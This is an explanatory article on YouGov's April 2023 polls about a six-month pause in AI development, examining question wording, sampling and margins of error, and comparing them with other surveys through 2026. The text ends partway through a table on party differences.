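# YouGov's April 2023 polls on a six-month pause in AI development

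## The open letter and YouGov's first poll

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov twice asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the first poll, dated April 3, 69% of 20,810 US adults backed a pause. In the second, which ran from April 7 to 11, YouGov tried three wordings of the question on 1,000 adult citizens and found support of 57% to 61%. Both polls followed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. What the 69% figure measures depends on how YouGov worded the question and who answered it.

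### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that same month, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also listed measures that would take lawmakers longer, such as new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not want "a pause on AI development in general", a limit that matters for interpreting the poll.

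The organisers soon had to explain how narrow their demand was. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), first published on March 31, describes the target as "a very small pool of actors" and exempts systems already on the market. Since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested applying the pause to training runs above some threshold of computation.

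The letter is dated March 22 but reached the news a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on March 29 that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded, gives the same date for his signature. Someone shared the embargoed text on social media too early, and false names got onto the list before the Future of Life Institute improved its checks. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the letter now has 31,810 signatories in total.

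### Three questions in order

YouGov (2023) first asked how likely people thought it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, reports that 6% said AI was already more intelligent, 57% thought it likely to become so and 23% thought it unlikely. Respondents had therefore just considered whether AI would surpass human intelligence when YouGov asked them about a pause.

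Before asking that pause question, YouGov (2023) told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had recently signed an open letter. It summarised the letter's demand and said the signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the letter's opening sentence. The table compares the letter's demand with YouGov's introduction and question.

| | Open letter | Introduction to the question | Question proper |
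|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pause | All AI labs, with governments as a backstop | "Researchers" | Nobody specified |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of "certain large-scale AI systems" | "Some kinds of AI development" |
| For how long | At least six months | At least six months, worldwide | Six months |

Each step from left to right makes the proposal vaguer. "Some kinds" matches the letter in one respect, since the signatories had also ruled out a general halt, but YouGov never told respondents which kinds. Respondents could say yes because they worried about faked photographs or military robots, without endorsing the letter's limit on training runs. The question also didn't distinguish a voluntary pause from a government ban, so respondents who would welcome the first and reject the second had no way to show it. The 69% is therefore best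 read as agreement that some part of AI development should stop for six months, which is weaker than agreement with the letter.

"Technology leaders" was also a loose description, since many professors had signed. The phrase probably lent the proposal some authority, because it suggests that the people building the technology wanted to stop. Because YouGov mentioned no critics of the letter, this version of the question is called the supporters-only wording here. YouGov tested it against two alternatives in the second poll.

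These were the answers to the pause question:

| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 41% |
| Somewhat support | 28% |
| Somewhat oppose | 9% |
| Strongly oppose | 4% |
| Not sure | 18% |

In total, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it, so more people were undecided than opposed. Among those who took a side, 84% were in favour. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents ten to one. However, "strongly" may mean less here than it would on abortion or taxes, because the letter had been in the news for five days and some respondents must have first learned of the idea of a pause from the introduction they had just read.

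Finally, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all, with 13% not sure. Concern about extinction cannot explain all of the support for a pause. Since 69% supported a pause and only 46% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, at least 23% of all respondents, or a third of the pause's supporters, supported it without that concern.

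YouGov released little technical detail with these numbers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper on a separate US survey about AI and morality, reports a repeat of YouGov's extinction question in 2023. In the repeat, 51.5% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll. The research team could not test whether the difference was due to chance because they did not have enough information about YouGov's results.

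### Who the 20,810 were

YouGov surveys people who have signed up for its opt-in panel, which any adult living in the United States can join, rather than telephoning random households. According to YouGov's *About our panel*, a short survey earns 500 to 1,000 points, and American members can convert their points once they have 25,000. Someone who takes only short surveys must therefore finish at least 25 before getting any reward. People who keep going that long are presumably a little unusual, at least in their patience.

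For each survey, YouGov chooses which panel members to invite, aiming for a group that resembles the population on traits such as age, gender, race, education and voting behaviour. YouGov's *Methodology* calls this nonprobability sampling. In a probability sample, people are selected at random and everyone in the population has a chance of being selected, but YouGov cannot select people who never joined its panel.

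The first poll appears to be one of YouGov's Daily Questions. On most weekdays, the company asks a large sample three topical questions. Visitors to its website can also answer them and watch a live tally, but YouGov's final figures include only answers given as part of a regular survey. If the April 3 poll followed this routine, its 20,810 respondents did not choose to answer it because the topic interested them.

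YouGov weights the responses it collects, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of respondents. Each of them then counts as 1.2 people, and each graduate counts as 0.8. YouGov weights its Daily Questions by age, gender, race, education and political party.

YouGov's longer polls, including the second poll on the pause, go through an extra stage called sample matching (YouGov, 2026). The company draws a random set of records from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. For each record, software finds the most similar member of YouGov's panel, using a weighted sum of the differences on each trait. These panel members, not the people in the survey records, answer the poll. YouGov then weights them with a propensity score, a statistical estimate of how likely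 a person with given traits is to come from the population file rather than the matched sample, and trims any weight that is too large.

Both methods rely on an assumption that YouGov calls ignorability, which is that panel members and non-members who are identical on every trait used in the matching would, on average, answer the survey the same way. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many traits. The assumption is harder to accept for the Daily Questions, which use only five.

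The assumption is also less safe for a poll about AI than for one about, say, baseball. YouGov gives computer use as an example of a trait it cannot match on, because everyone on the panel has some experience of computers. Familiarity with technology is related to opinions about AI. In the second poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to favour the pause, but also more likely to oppose it and much less likely to be unsure. If the panel overrepresents such people, the 18% "not sure" in the first poll is probably too low. It is harder to guess whether the 69% in favour is too high or too low.

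People without internet access are a smaller source of uncertainty than the many people who are online but have never joined a survey panel. YouGov says over 95% of Americans have internet access. Even if none of the remaining 5% supported a pause, and the poll were exactly right about everyone else, national support would still be close to 66%.

### What a large sample buys

A poll's margin of error is the range within which its result could differ from the true figure through chance in who got sampled, usually at 95% confidence. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the formula is

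margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at 0.69 and *n* at 20,810, that gives about 0.6 percentage points. Counting some respondents more than others makes the estimate less precise, so the margin widens as the weights vary more. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 citizens that June, lists weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.627. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.627²), or 1.18, which turns an unweighted margin of 2.2 points into the 2.6 that YouGov published. If the weights in the April poll varied about as much, its margin was roughly 0.7 points.

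That is very precise, more so than a national total needs to be. YouGov's general population surveys typically have 1,000 to 2,000 respondents. Because the margin of error depends on the square root of the sample size, a sample twenty times as large makes the margin only about four and a half times smaller.

More important, a larger sample does not reduce some errors. All 20,810 respondents got the same introduction about technology leaders and profound risks. If it raised support by five points, it would have done so among 1,000 people or a million. Similarly, if people who join survey panels like the idea of a pause more than otherwise similar people who don't, inviting more panel members reproduces that difference with greater precision. YouGov acknowledges in its general guidance that the margin of error covers only sampling variability, not errors from question wording, differences in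 people's willingness to take surveys, or respondents who shade their answers to look good. Weighting also cannot correct for a trait that is not among the weights. The size of the first poll is therefore good evidence that the result was not a fluke of sampling, but it is not evidence that the question was fair.

### Differences between groups

A sample this large does help in comparing groups. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up about a third of it, a two-point gap between two of them would be larger than chance normally produces. The results page had a menu for splitting the totals by group. But YouGov's article on the two polls and AI Impacts' catalogue did not include the splits for the pause question, and no figures for support by party, age, sex or race have surfaced elsewhere.

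One early reader looked through the tables without running statistical tests and saw no clear effect of age or race on support for a pause, especially when the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers were combined. A reader could easily miss a small difference this way, but should notice a gap of twenty points.

YouGov's first poll found a strong age effect on concern about AI ending humanity, with older Americans less concerned. In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, against 30% of people aged 65 and over. But if the reading by eye is right, older people backed a pause about as readily as younger people. This fits the earlier arithmetic, by which a sizeable share of supporters must have had reasons other than concern about extinction.

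The closest evidence on party differences comes from another pollster, which asked a different question. Data for Progress' *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* reports that 56% of respondents wanted the United States to slow AI progress even if this reduced short-term growth and international competitiveness. This included 58% of Republicans, 57% of independents and 52% of Democrats. AI Impacts dates the survey to March 24, days before the open letter made news, gives its size as 1,194 likely voters, and warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda. With perhaps 400 people in each party group, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between two of them, so the six-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is not evidence of a real divide. The survey makes a deep partisan split over the pause in early April look unlikely, but it is no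 substitute for the missing party figures on the pause itself.

### Who wrote the results up

YouGov published the first poll as a set of results pages, without an article. Its article followed in mid-April, after the second poll was complete, and a later YouGov piece links to it under the title *AI doomsday worries many Americans*. The later piece credits Carl Bialik and Taylor Orth as contributors, but it is not established who wrote the April 2023 article.

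Credit for the two April 2023 polls belongs to YouGov as publisher. The evidence does not support crediting Linley Sanders, then a data journalist on YouGov's US news team, who was publishing several poll stories a week that spring. YouGov's page of Sanders's articles, *Linley Sanders*, lists pieces from those months on Donald Trump's indictment, book bans and pizza toppings, but none on AI. The last is dated June 29, 2023. Sanders later moved to the Associated Press and still reports on polls there. PBS News' *Linley Sanders, Associated Press* includes an April 2026 story about a survey on why Americans turn to AI for health advice.

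## How the wording affected the answer

Within days of the first poll, readers objected that the wording of the pause question encouraged people to answer yes. YouGov (2023) had cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, but no critics. Someone with no view could follow the leaders, or guess which answer the pollster hoped for and give it. The objectors wanted a question that presented both sides or neither.

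YouGov replied with the second poll, in which it randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings. About a third saw the plain wording, with only the closing question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Another third saw the same supporters-only wording as in the first poll. The rest saw the two-sided wording, which added that critics thought the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits".

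With the plain wording, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% and opposition 19% with the supporters-only wording, and 60% and 20% with the two-sided wording. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

Because the three groups were drawn at random, any differences between them, such as in age or how closely they followed the news, were due to chance. The experiment's weakness is its small size.

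### What 333 people per wording can show

With 1,000 respondents and three wordings, each group had about 333 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is larger than the margin on either result, because chance affects both:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

With 333 people in each group and support at 57% and 61%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points. The supporters-only wording got 4 points more support than the plain one, so its true effect could have been anything from lowering support by 3.5 points to raising it by 11.5. Weighting widens this range. If the weights varied as much as in the June 2023 poll discussed earlier, the margin was nearly 9 points.

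The result is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with the one-sided introduction having added ten points. If the true effect were 4 points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per wording for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that size. Its first poll had enough people, with 20,810 respondents. If YouGov had split them among the three wordings, the margin of error on each comparison would have been under 2 points.

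A majority backed the pause even when the question contained no arguments. With the plain wording, support was 57%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, or 6 after a similar allowance for weighting, and opposition was far lower. The one-sided introduction therefore did not create the majority, though it may have made it larger.

The order of the questions could also have hidden an effect of the wording. Before the pause question, respondents answered a series of questions about the end of the human race, including how likely AI was to cause it. Even those who saw the plain wording had therefore just been thinking about AI as a danger, and a phrase about "profound risks" may have added little for the others. Without the earlier questions, answers to the three wordings might have differed more.

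The two-sided wording was also unbalanced. It described supporters of the pause as "more than 1,000 technology leaders" but opponents only as "critics", without giving their number or profession. Respondents who rely on authority rather than argument would still have had a reason to support the pause.

### Eight points between the polls

The same supporters-only wording got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, or 6 allowing for weighting, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the 8-point drop. Most of the drop was matched by a rise in opposition, from 13% to 19%, while the undecided share rose only from 18% to 20%. Something other than the wording of the pause question changed support by about twice as much as the largest difference between wordings in the second poll.

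One possible explanation is a question-order effect. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the opening question about AI becoming more intelligent than people. Before asking about the pause, it asked about human extinction in general and then about nine possible causes, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, asteroids and an alien invasion. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower support for a pause. Thinking about extinction could make a pause more attractive, but AI may also seem less urgent when listed with other threats. Two-thirds of people were concerned about nuclear weapons, and fewer than half about AI.

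YouGov had changed the order because it worried that asking first about the pause, in a question that mentioned profound risks, had inflated concern about extinction. That concern barely changed, with 46% at least somewhat concerned in both polls, which is good evidence that the extinction result did not depend much on order. The pause result did change, so the same conclusion can't be drawn about it.

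Another possible explanation is that support fell between the two polls. YouGov conducted the first five days after the letter made the news and the second between nine and thirteen days after, and critics had responded to the letter in the interval. But another pollster's results make a rapid fall less likely. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 adults online from April 3 to 6, the same week as YouGov's first poll, and found 56% supporting "a pause on the development of advanced AI", 21% opposing it and 23% with no opinion. YouGov found almost exactly the same with its plain wording a week later.

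Morning Consult also exposed its respondents to the case for a pause before asking whether they supported one. It told them that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other prominent technologists wanted a pause, and asked how concerned they were about AI becoming sentient or threatening human existence. Its question differed from YouGov's in other ways: it gave no length for the pause and presented it as a way to regulate AI. Even so, YouGov's 69% looks high for that week as well as in comparison with later results.

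The change from polling adults to polling adult citizens can explain very little of the drop in support. Non-citizens make up less than a tenth of US adults, and even if all of them supported a pause, they would have to make up at least a fifth to account for the whole drop.

Differences in survey format may also have affected the answer. The first poll was probably a short Daily Questions survey, while the second was a longer questionnaire that used sample matching and weighted responses by more traits, such as voter registration and presidential vote. Because YouGov changed the format, question order and timing all at once, their effects cannot be separated using the published data. To isolate the effect of question order, for example, a pollster would have to randomise the order within a single poll.

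### A more balanced text and a neutral option

The think tank Rethink Priorities repeated the pause question that same April with wording meant to be fairer. Elsey and Moss (2023) explain in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that they wanted to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the researcher wants. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", so that both sides had the same standing. They also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov had not.

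Elsey and Moss found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Their 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in studies for pay. Because this pool does not mirror the population, they adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. They modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the model to predict the answer for each combination of traits. They then averaged the predictions according to how common each combination is among US adults. Like weighting, this method cannot correct for traits the model leaves out.

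The share supporting a pause was 60% with YouGov's two-sided wording and 51% here, partly because this question offered a neutral option. Some people who would otherwise have leaned one way can choose that option, which lowers the figure even if nobody changes their mind about the pause. Counting supporters as a share of those who took a side removes part of this difference.

| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Neither | Supporters among those who took a side |
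|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll, supporters-only | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| Second poll, supporters-only | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| Second poll, two-sided | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Second poll, plain | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| Morning Consult, "advanced AI" | 56% | 21% | 23% | 73% |
| Rethink Priorities, balanced text | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

The neutral option explains only part of the gap. In YouGov's two-sided group, 80% took a side, compared with 76% in Rethink Priorities' survey. If three-quarters of that 76% had supported a pause, the same proportion as in YouGov's group, support would have been 57%. So roughly 3 of the 9 points come from fewer people taking a side, and the other 6 from a smaller share of those who did supporting a pause.

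The more even text is a likelier cause of the 6 points than the neutral option. A neutral option could shift the balance between supporters and opponents by drawing more lukewarm supporters than lukewarm opponents, but the first poll suggests the opposite effect. Only 41% of its supporters chose "somewhat", compared with about 69% of its opponents, so a neutral option that drew lukewarm people equally from both sides would have raised the supporters' share. The different pool of respondents and the statistical model could also have contributed to the 6 points. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral framing might explain the lower support, but they still judged the finding robust because supporters outnumbered opponents two to one.

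Differences in how many people take no side can also distort comparisons between groups. Morning Consult found that 61% of men and 51% of women supported a pause, but 30% of women had no opinion, compared with 16% of men. Among those who took a side, 73% of both men and women were in favour. Elsey and Moss, whose survey had few "don't know" answers, found that men were less supportive than women and about one and a half times as likely to be opposed.

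The two surveys agree more closely on age and party. The oldest respondents were the most supportive in both. In Morning Consult's survey, 67% of people aged 65 and over backed a pause, compared with 49% of those under 35. YouGov found the opposite age pattern for concern about extinction. Support was 61% among Republicans, 58% among Democrats and 48% among independents, who were also the least likely to have an opinion. Elsey and Moss found no difference by party.

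### Asking from the critics' side

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series on how Americans view AI, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults from several commercial panels between May and July 2023. They repeated YouGov's supporters-only wording exactly. They also asked a version that gave only the opposing argument, which none of these polls did. It said that critics of the letter argued AI research could bring large social and economic benefits, then ended with the same question.

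*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the paper that also repeated YouGov's extinction question, reports 69.1% support for a pause with YouGov's wording and 65.9% with the critics' version.

The first number is a second reason to doubt that support simply faded after the letter. Between one and four months later, with different respondents, the supporters-only wording got the same support as in YouGov's first poll and 8 points more than in its second. The survey's other statements may have raised support, though. Some were about AI causing human extinction and banning data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and many respondents had probably rated some of these before they reached the pause.

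The second number is the best available evidence on one-sided framing because it comes from replacing the supporters' case with the critics' case rather than adding a sentence to it. Support for the pause fell only 3.2 points with the critics' version. If people had mostly been following whichever side the question presented, support should have fallen much further.

However, 3.2 points may be too low an estimate. Pauketat and colleagues do not describe splitting the sample, so the same people apparently answered both versions. Someone who has just said yes to a pause may say yes again to be consistent. Anyone who saw the supporters' version first would also have remembered the 1,000 technology leaders, and so would have had both sides in mind when answering the critics' version. The critics' version again didn't say how many critics there were or what they did, and it left out the claim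 that the letter exaggerated the risks.

Whether the gap could be due to chance also depends on the survey design. If each version went to a separate group of 1,099 people, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.9 points, which is larger than the gap. If the same people answered both versions, the margin would be smaller. For example, if 15% of them changed their answer, it would be about 2.3 points, and the effect would be real but small. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* acknowledges that its survey did not vary framings systematically. An experiment that did so would show the critics' version to people who had never seen the other one.

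### Opinions formed on the spot

Even a perfect wording experiment would not show how much thought respondents had given the issue. Most had probably never considered a six-month pause on AI development before the letter, and many may have formed an opinion in the few seconds they took to read the question. Elsey and Moss worry about eliciting such "pseudo-opinions", and were already running a qualitative project to learn how people think about the subject. If nearly everyone has the same quick reaction to the words "pause" and "AI", support will be similar across wordings but still shallow.

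A few survey results suggest that some people held their views on slowing AI loosely. In Morning Consult's survey, 67% of adults had not used any AI application in the past month. Among the people Elsey and Moss surveyed, 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% of respondents to the AIMS supplement supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. The percentages exclude people with no opinion, so they can't be added exactly, but they imply that some respondents agreed with both statements. The pause question is less likely to prompt people to agree with whatever they read, because it offers "support" and "oppose" together.

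Respondents' answers still reflected their general attitude to AI, even if they had no settled view of the proposed pause. Elsey and Moss found that people who worried more about AI, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years, were more likely to support a pause. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose it.

Many people also said they had no view. In Morning Consult's survey, 30% of those who had not used AI in the past month gave no opinion on a pause, against 8% of weekly users. The survey also asked whether respondents had heard of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task a human can, or the "singularity", the point at which such AI exceeds human intelligence. Of those who had heard at least something about either, 11% gave no opinion on the pause, against about 42% of the rest. Among those who did take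 a side, the share in favour was almost the same in both groups, at 73% and 72% respectively, so support did not come mainly from people who had never heard of the subject.

YouGov's polls measured a general attitude rather than a judgement on a detailed policy. All of the wordings ended with the same vague proposal, which left out who would enforce the pause, any cost, and the technical threshold for the systems it would cover. Comparing the different introductions therefore cannot show how people would respond to a proposal that included those details. The Data for Progress survey mentioned an economic cost and still found a majority for slowing AI, but it did not ask about this pause.

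The wordings did not say who would enforce the pause, and this omission may have mattered most. Elsey and Moss found that Democrats were more favourable than others to a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, but that opinion on the pause did not differ by party. They suggest that respondents may have pictured the labs pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. If so, a question about a government-imposed pause could have divided the parties, which none of these wordings did.

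## How the result was cited, and what later polls found

### Who repeated the 69%

The early reader who had gone through YouGov's tables by eye posted a summary online. They put "some kinds of AI development" in quotation marks and warned that the introduction might have influenced the answers. A commenter agreed, and someone later added the lower figures from the second poll. People who read the whole exchange saw both the 69% figure and the main reasons to doubt it.

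*Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives the figure as "almost 70 percent". It keeps the words "some kinds of" but omits the question's introduction. It also omits the second poll, in which YouGov found lower support, although it mentions a survey from mid-June 2023, two months after that poll.

Reason cited the figure as a sign that the public was too frightened. It also cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of adults thought AI could threaten civilisation, and blamed science fiction for much of the fear. The economist Robin Hanson told the magazine that people become far more scared when a technology threatens to change society fundamentally. A high figure helped Reason's argument as much as it would have helped a campaigner for a pause. Reason overlooked the fact that YouGov had told respondents about the signatories' fears and nobody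 else's, which would have supported its argument.

People who followed AI polling closely tended to use the second poll. In its catalogue, AI Impacts lists the 69% with a note that respondents had just read "a pro-pause message". Its *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) omits the figure from its list of results on pausing and gives the second poll's plain wording instead. Elsey and Moss also quoted the second poll's range when they explained their own version of the question. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports the 46% in the second poll who were concerned about extinction and does not mention the pause.

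A handful of examples cannot show how widely the 69% circulated, and none of these shows that it affected a policy.

### YouGov's repeats in 2023

YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development two more times in 2023. AI Impacts reports that in June, 30% of 2,000 citizens strongly supported a pause, 26% somewhat supported it and 20% opposed it. In August, YouGov found 57% support among 1,000 citizens and said the shares in June and April had been similar. Support was similar in the second April poll, but in the first it was 12 points higher than in August.

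AI Impacts usually notes when respondents read arguments before answering, but it has no such note for the June or August polls, so YouGov probably used the plain wording from the second April poll. If so, support on the same question hardly changed between April and August, although samples of this size are too small to rule out a change of a few points.

The September summary from AI Impacts misreports the August result as 58% strongly in support and 22% somewhat, which would put total support at 80% and leave 1% undecided. The catalogue has 36% strongly and 22% somewhat, so the author evidently typed the 58% total in place of the "strongly" figure. That total is one point higher than YouGov's 57%, probably because of rounding. For example, 35.6% and 21.8% round to 36% and 22%, but their sum, 57.4%, rounds to 57%.

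### One group of voters, four questions

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters in July 2023 and published the first results in August. The survey included several questions about slowing AI, and AI Impacts lists these answers:

| What voters were choosing or judging | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately" or speeding up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
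| Slowing development and deployment, or doing both more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| Whether stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good | 62% | 26% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The same people answered all four questions in one survey, so a different sample or a change in the news cannot explain the 33-point range. At least 23% of voters preferred slowing AI down but did not support a legally enforced pause. If four pollsters had each asked one of these questions, a year apart, the results could have looked like a sharp fall in public caution.

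The last question comes closest to addressing the gap Elsey and Moss had noticed, because it says the law would enforce the pause. Support was lower than the 57% YouGov found in August, but about twice the opposition. Legal enforcement may not explain the whole difference, because AIPI's question also set no time limit and covered "advanced" research, and AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adult citizens.

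AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) highlights the 72% who wanted to slow down, but not the 49% who supported a legal pause. It reports that only 8% preferred speeding up, while AI Impacts gives 12%. In the "slowly and deliberately" question, 8% chose speeding up, so AIPI may have combined answers from two questions. The Hill reported the 72% figure in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, which describes AIPI as a think tank.

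A ban is less popular than a pause. In a survey by the research company Public First, listed by AI Impacts and conducted days before the open letter made news, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. Americans still seemed to distinguish slowing from stopping three years later. They want to slow AI development "but not stop it", according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a September 2026 poll.

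### Pauses that end on a condition

In 2025 two pollsters asked about pauses that would last until a condition was met, rather than for six months. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4. Verasight told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. Of those surveyed, 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure.

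Those figures look very similar to those in YouGov's first poll, and both questions credit the proposal to people with expertise and mention no opponents. The rise from 57% in August 2023 to 67% is therefore weak evidence that support grew. Verasight's question also gave the pause a purpose and named a type of system that many people would find threatening, where YouGov had said only "some kinds".

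The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, published its own survey in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. On paper, this is a far more demanding proposal than a six-month pause, because it could last indefinitely if nobody proved the technology safe. It still got at least as much support as YouGov's plain wording, which suggests that respondents paid more attention to the word "safety" than to how long a pause might last.

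Bryson Gillette gave respondents more background than YouGov did. They read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which would far exceed them. They also read that both technologies were controversial, with proponents and critics of each, and that, according to many AI researchers, the step from the first to the second could take months or even weeks.

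Respondents could support more than one approach. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of all respondents must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Someone could consistently want a pause first and regulated development afterwards. But because of this overlap, support for a pause does not measure how many people would choose it over regulation. When the firm asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% said it should never be developed.

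Other polls from 2025 made respondents choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Gallup poll, about 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted it to put speed first even at the cost of those rules, and 11% were unsure. Someone who supports ordinary safety testing but opposes any pause could choose the cautious answer in either poll.

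### Is AI developing too fast?

By 2026 pollsters were asking people to judge the pace of AI more often than proposals to change it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. YouGov asked a similar question in May, for The Economist, and again in late July (YouGov, 2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey from September 24 to 28 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

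The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Survey in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

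The eight-point drop in YouGov's results between May and July came from a change in the answer options. The May answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option, while in July about 11% gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, the split was 71%, 27% and 2% both times.

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 people from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, which avoids the main weakness of YouGov's opt-in panel. Fewer people said AI was developing "too fast" than in YouGov's May poll, and more said "too slow", but a clear majority still chose "too fast". The general wariness in YouGov's polls is therefore unlikely to come merely from the kind of person who joins a survey panel. AP-NORC did not report a question about a pause, so its survey can't be used to check the level of support for one.

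People can think AI is developing too fast without favoring a particular remedy. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver for the Associated Press who was mainly worried about losing work to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry might prefer job protection to a halt in training new models.

Leaders and staff of AI companies called for slower development in 2026, and President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders describe the leaders' calls alongside the AP-NORC poll but do not report anyone citing polls to support those calls.

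### What changed when the question stayed the same

A few questions stayed the same, and they are a better guide to change than comparing answers about a pause with answers about pace. From March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 citizens and repeated its question about AI ending the human race. 45% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in both April 2023 polls. The share who wanted AI to be more regulated was 75%, compared with 78% in August 2023. Both differences could be due to chance.

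In 2026, YouGov also asked again whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already was, up from 6% in the first poll, and 44% thought it likely to happen, down from 57%. The combined share fell from 63% to 54%, although AI had improved enormously in those three years. The comparison is imperfect, because the question opened a short survey in 2023 and came late in a long one in 2026. YouGov did not publish the results of 55 other questions from the 2026 survey, and none of the published questions asked about a pause.

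Fox News found a larger change in general worry about AI. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier, and up 13 points among voters under 30. Worry about AI can evidently grow while concern about extinction stays level, which is another reason not to substitute one for the other.

### Party and age

In spring 2023 Republicans had been at least as favourable to a pause as Democrats in Morning Consult's poll, and Elsey and Moss found no difference by party. The later polls consistently show Democrats as the more cautious party:

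| Survey and cautious answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
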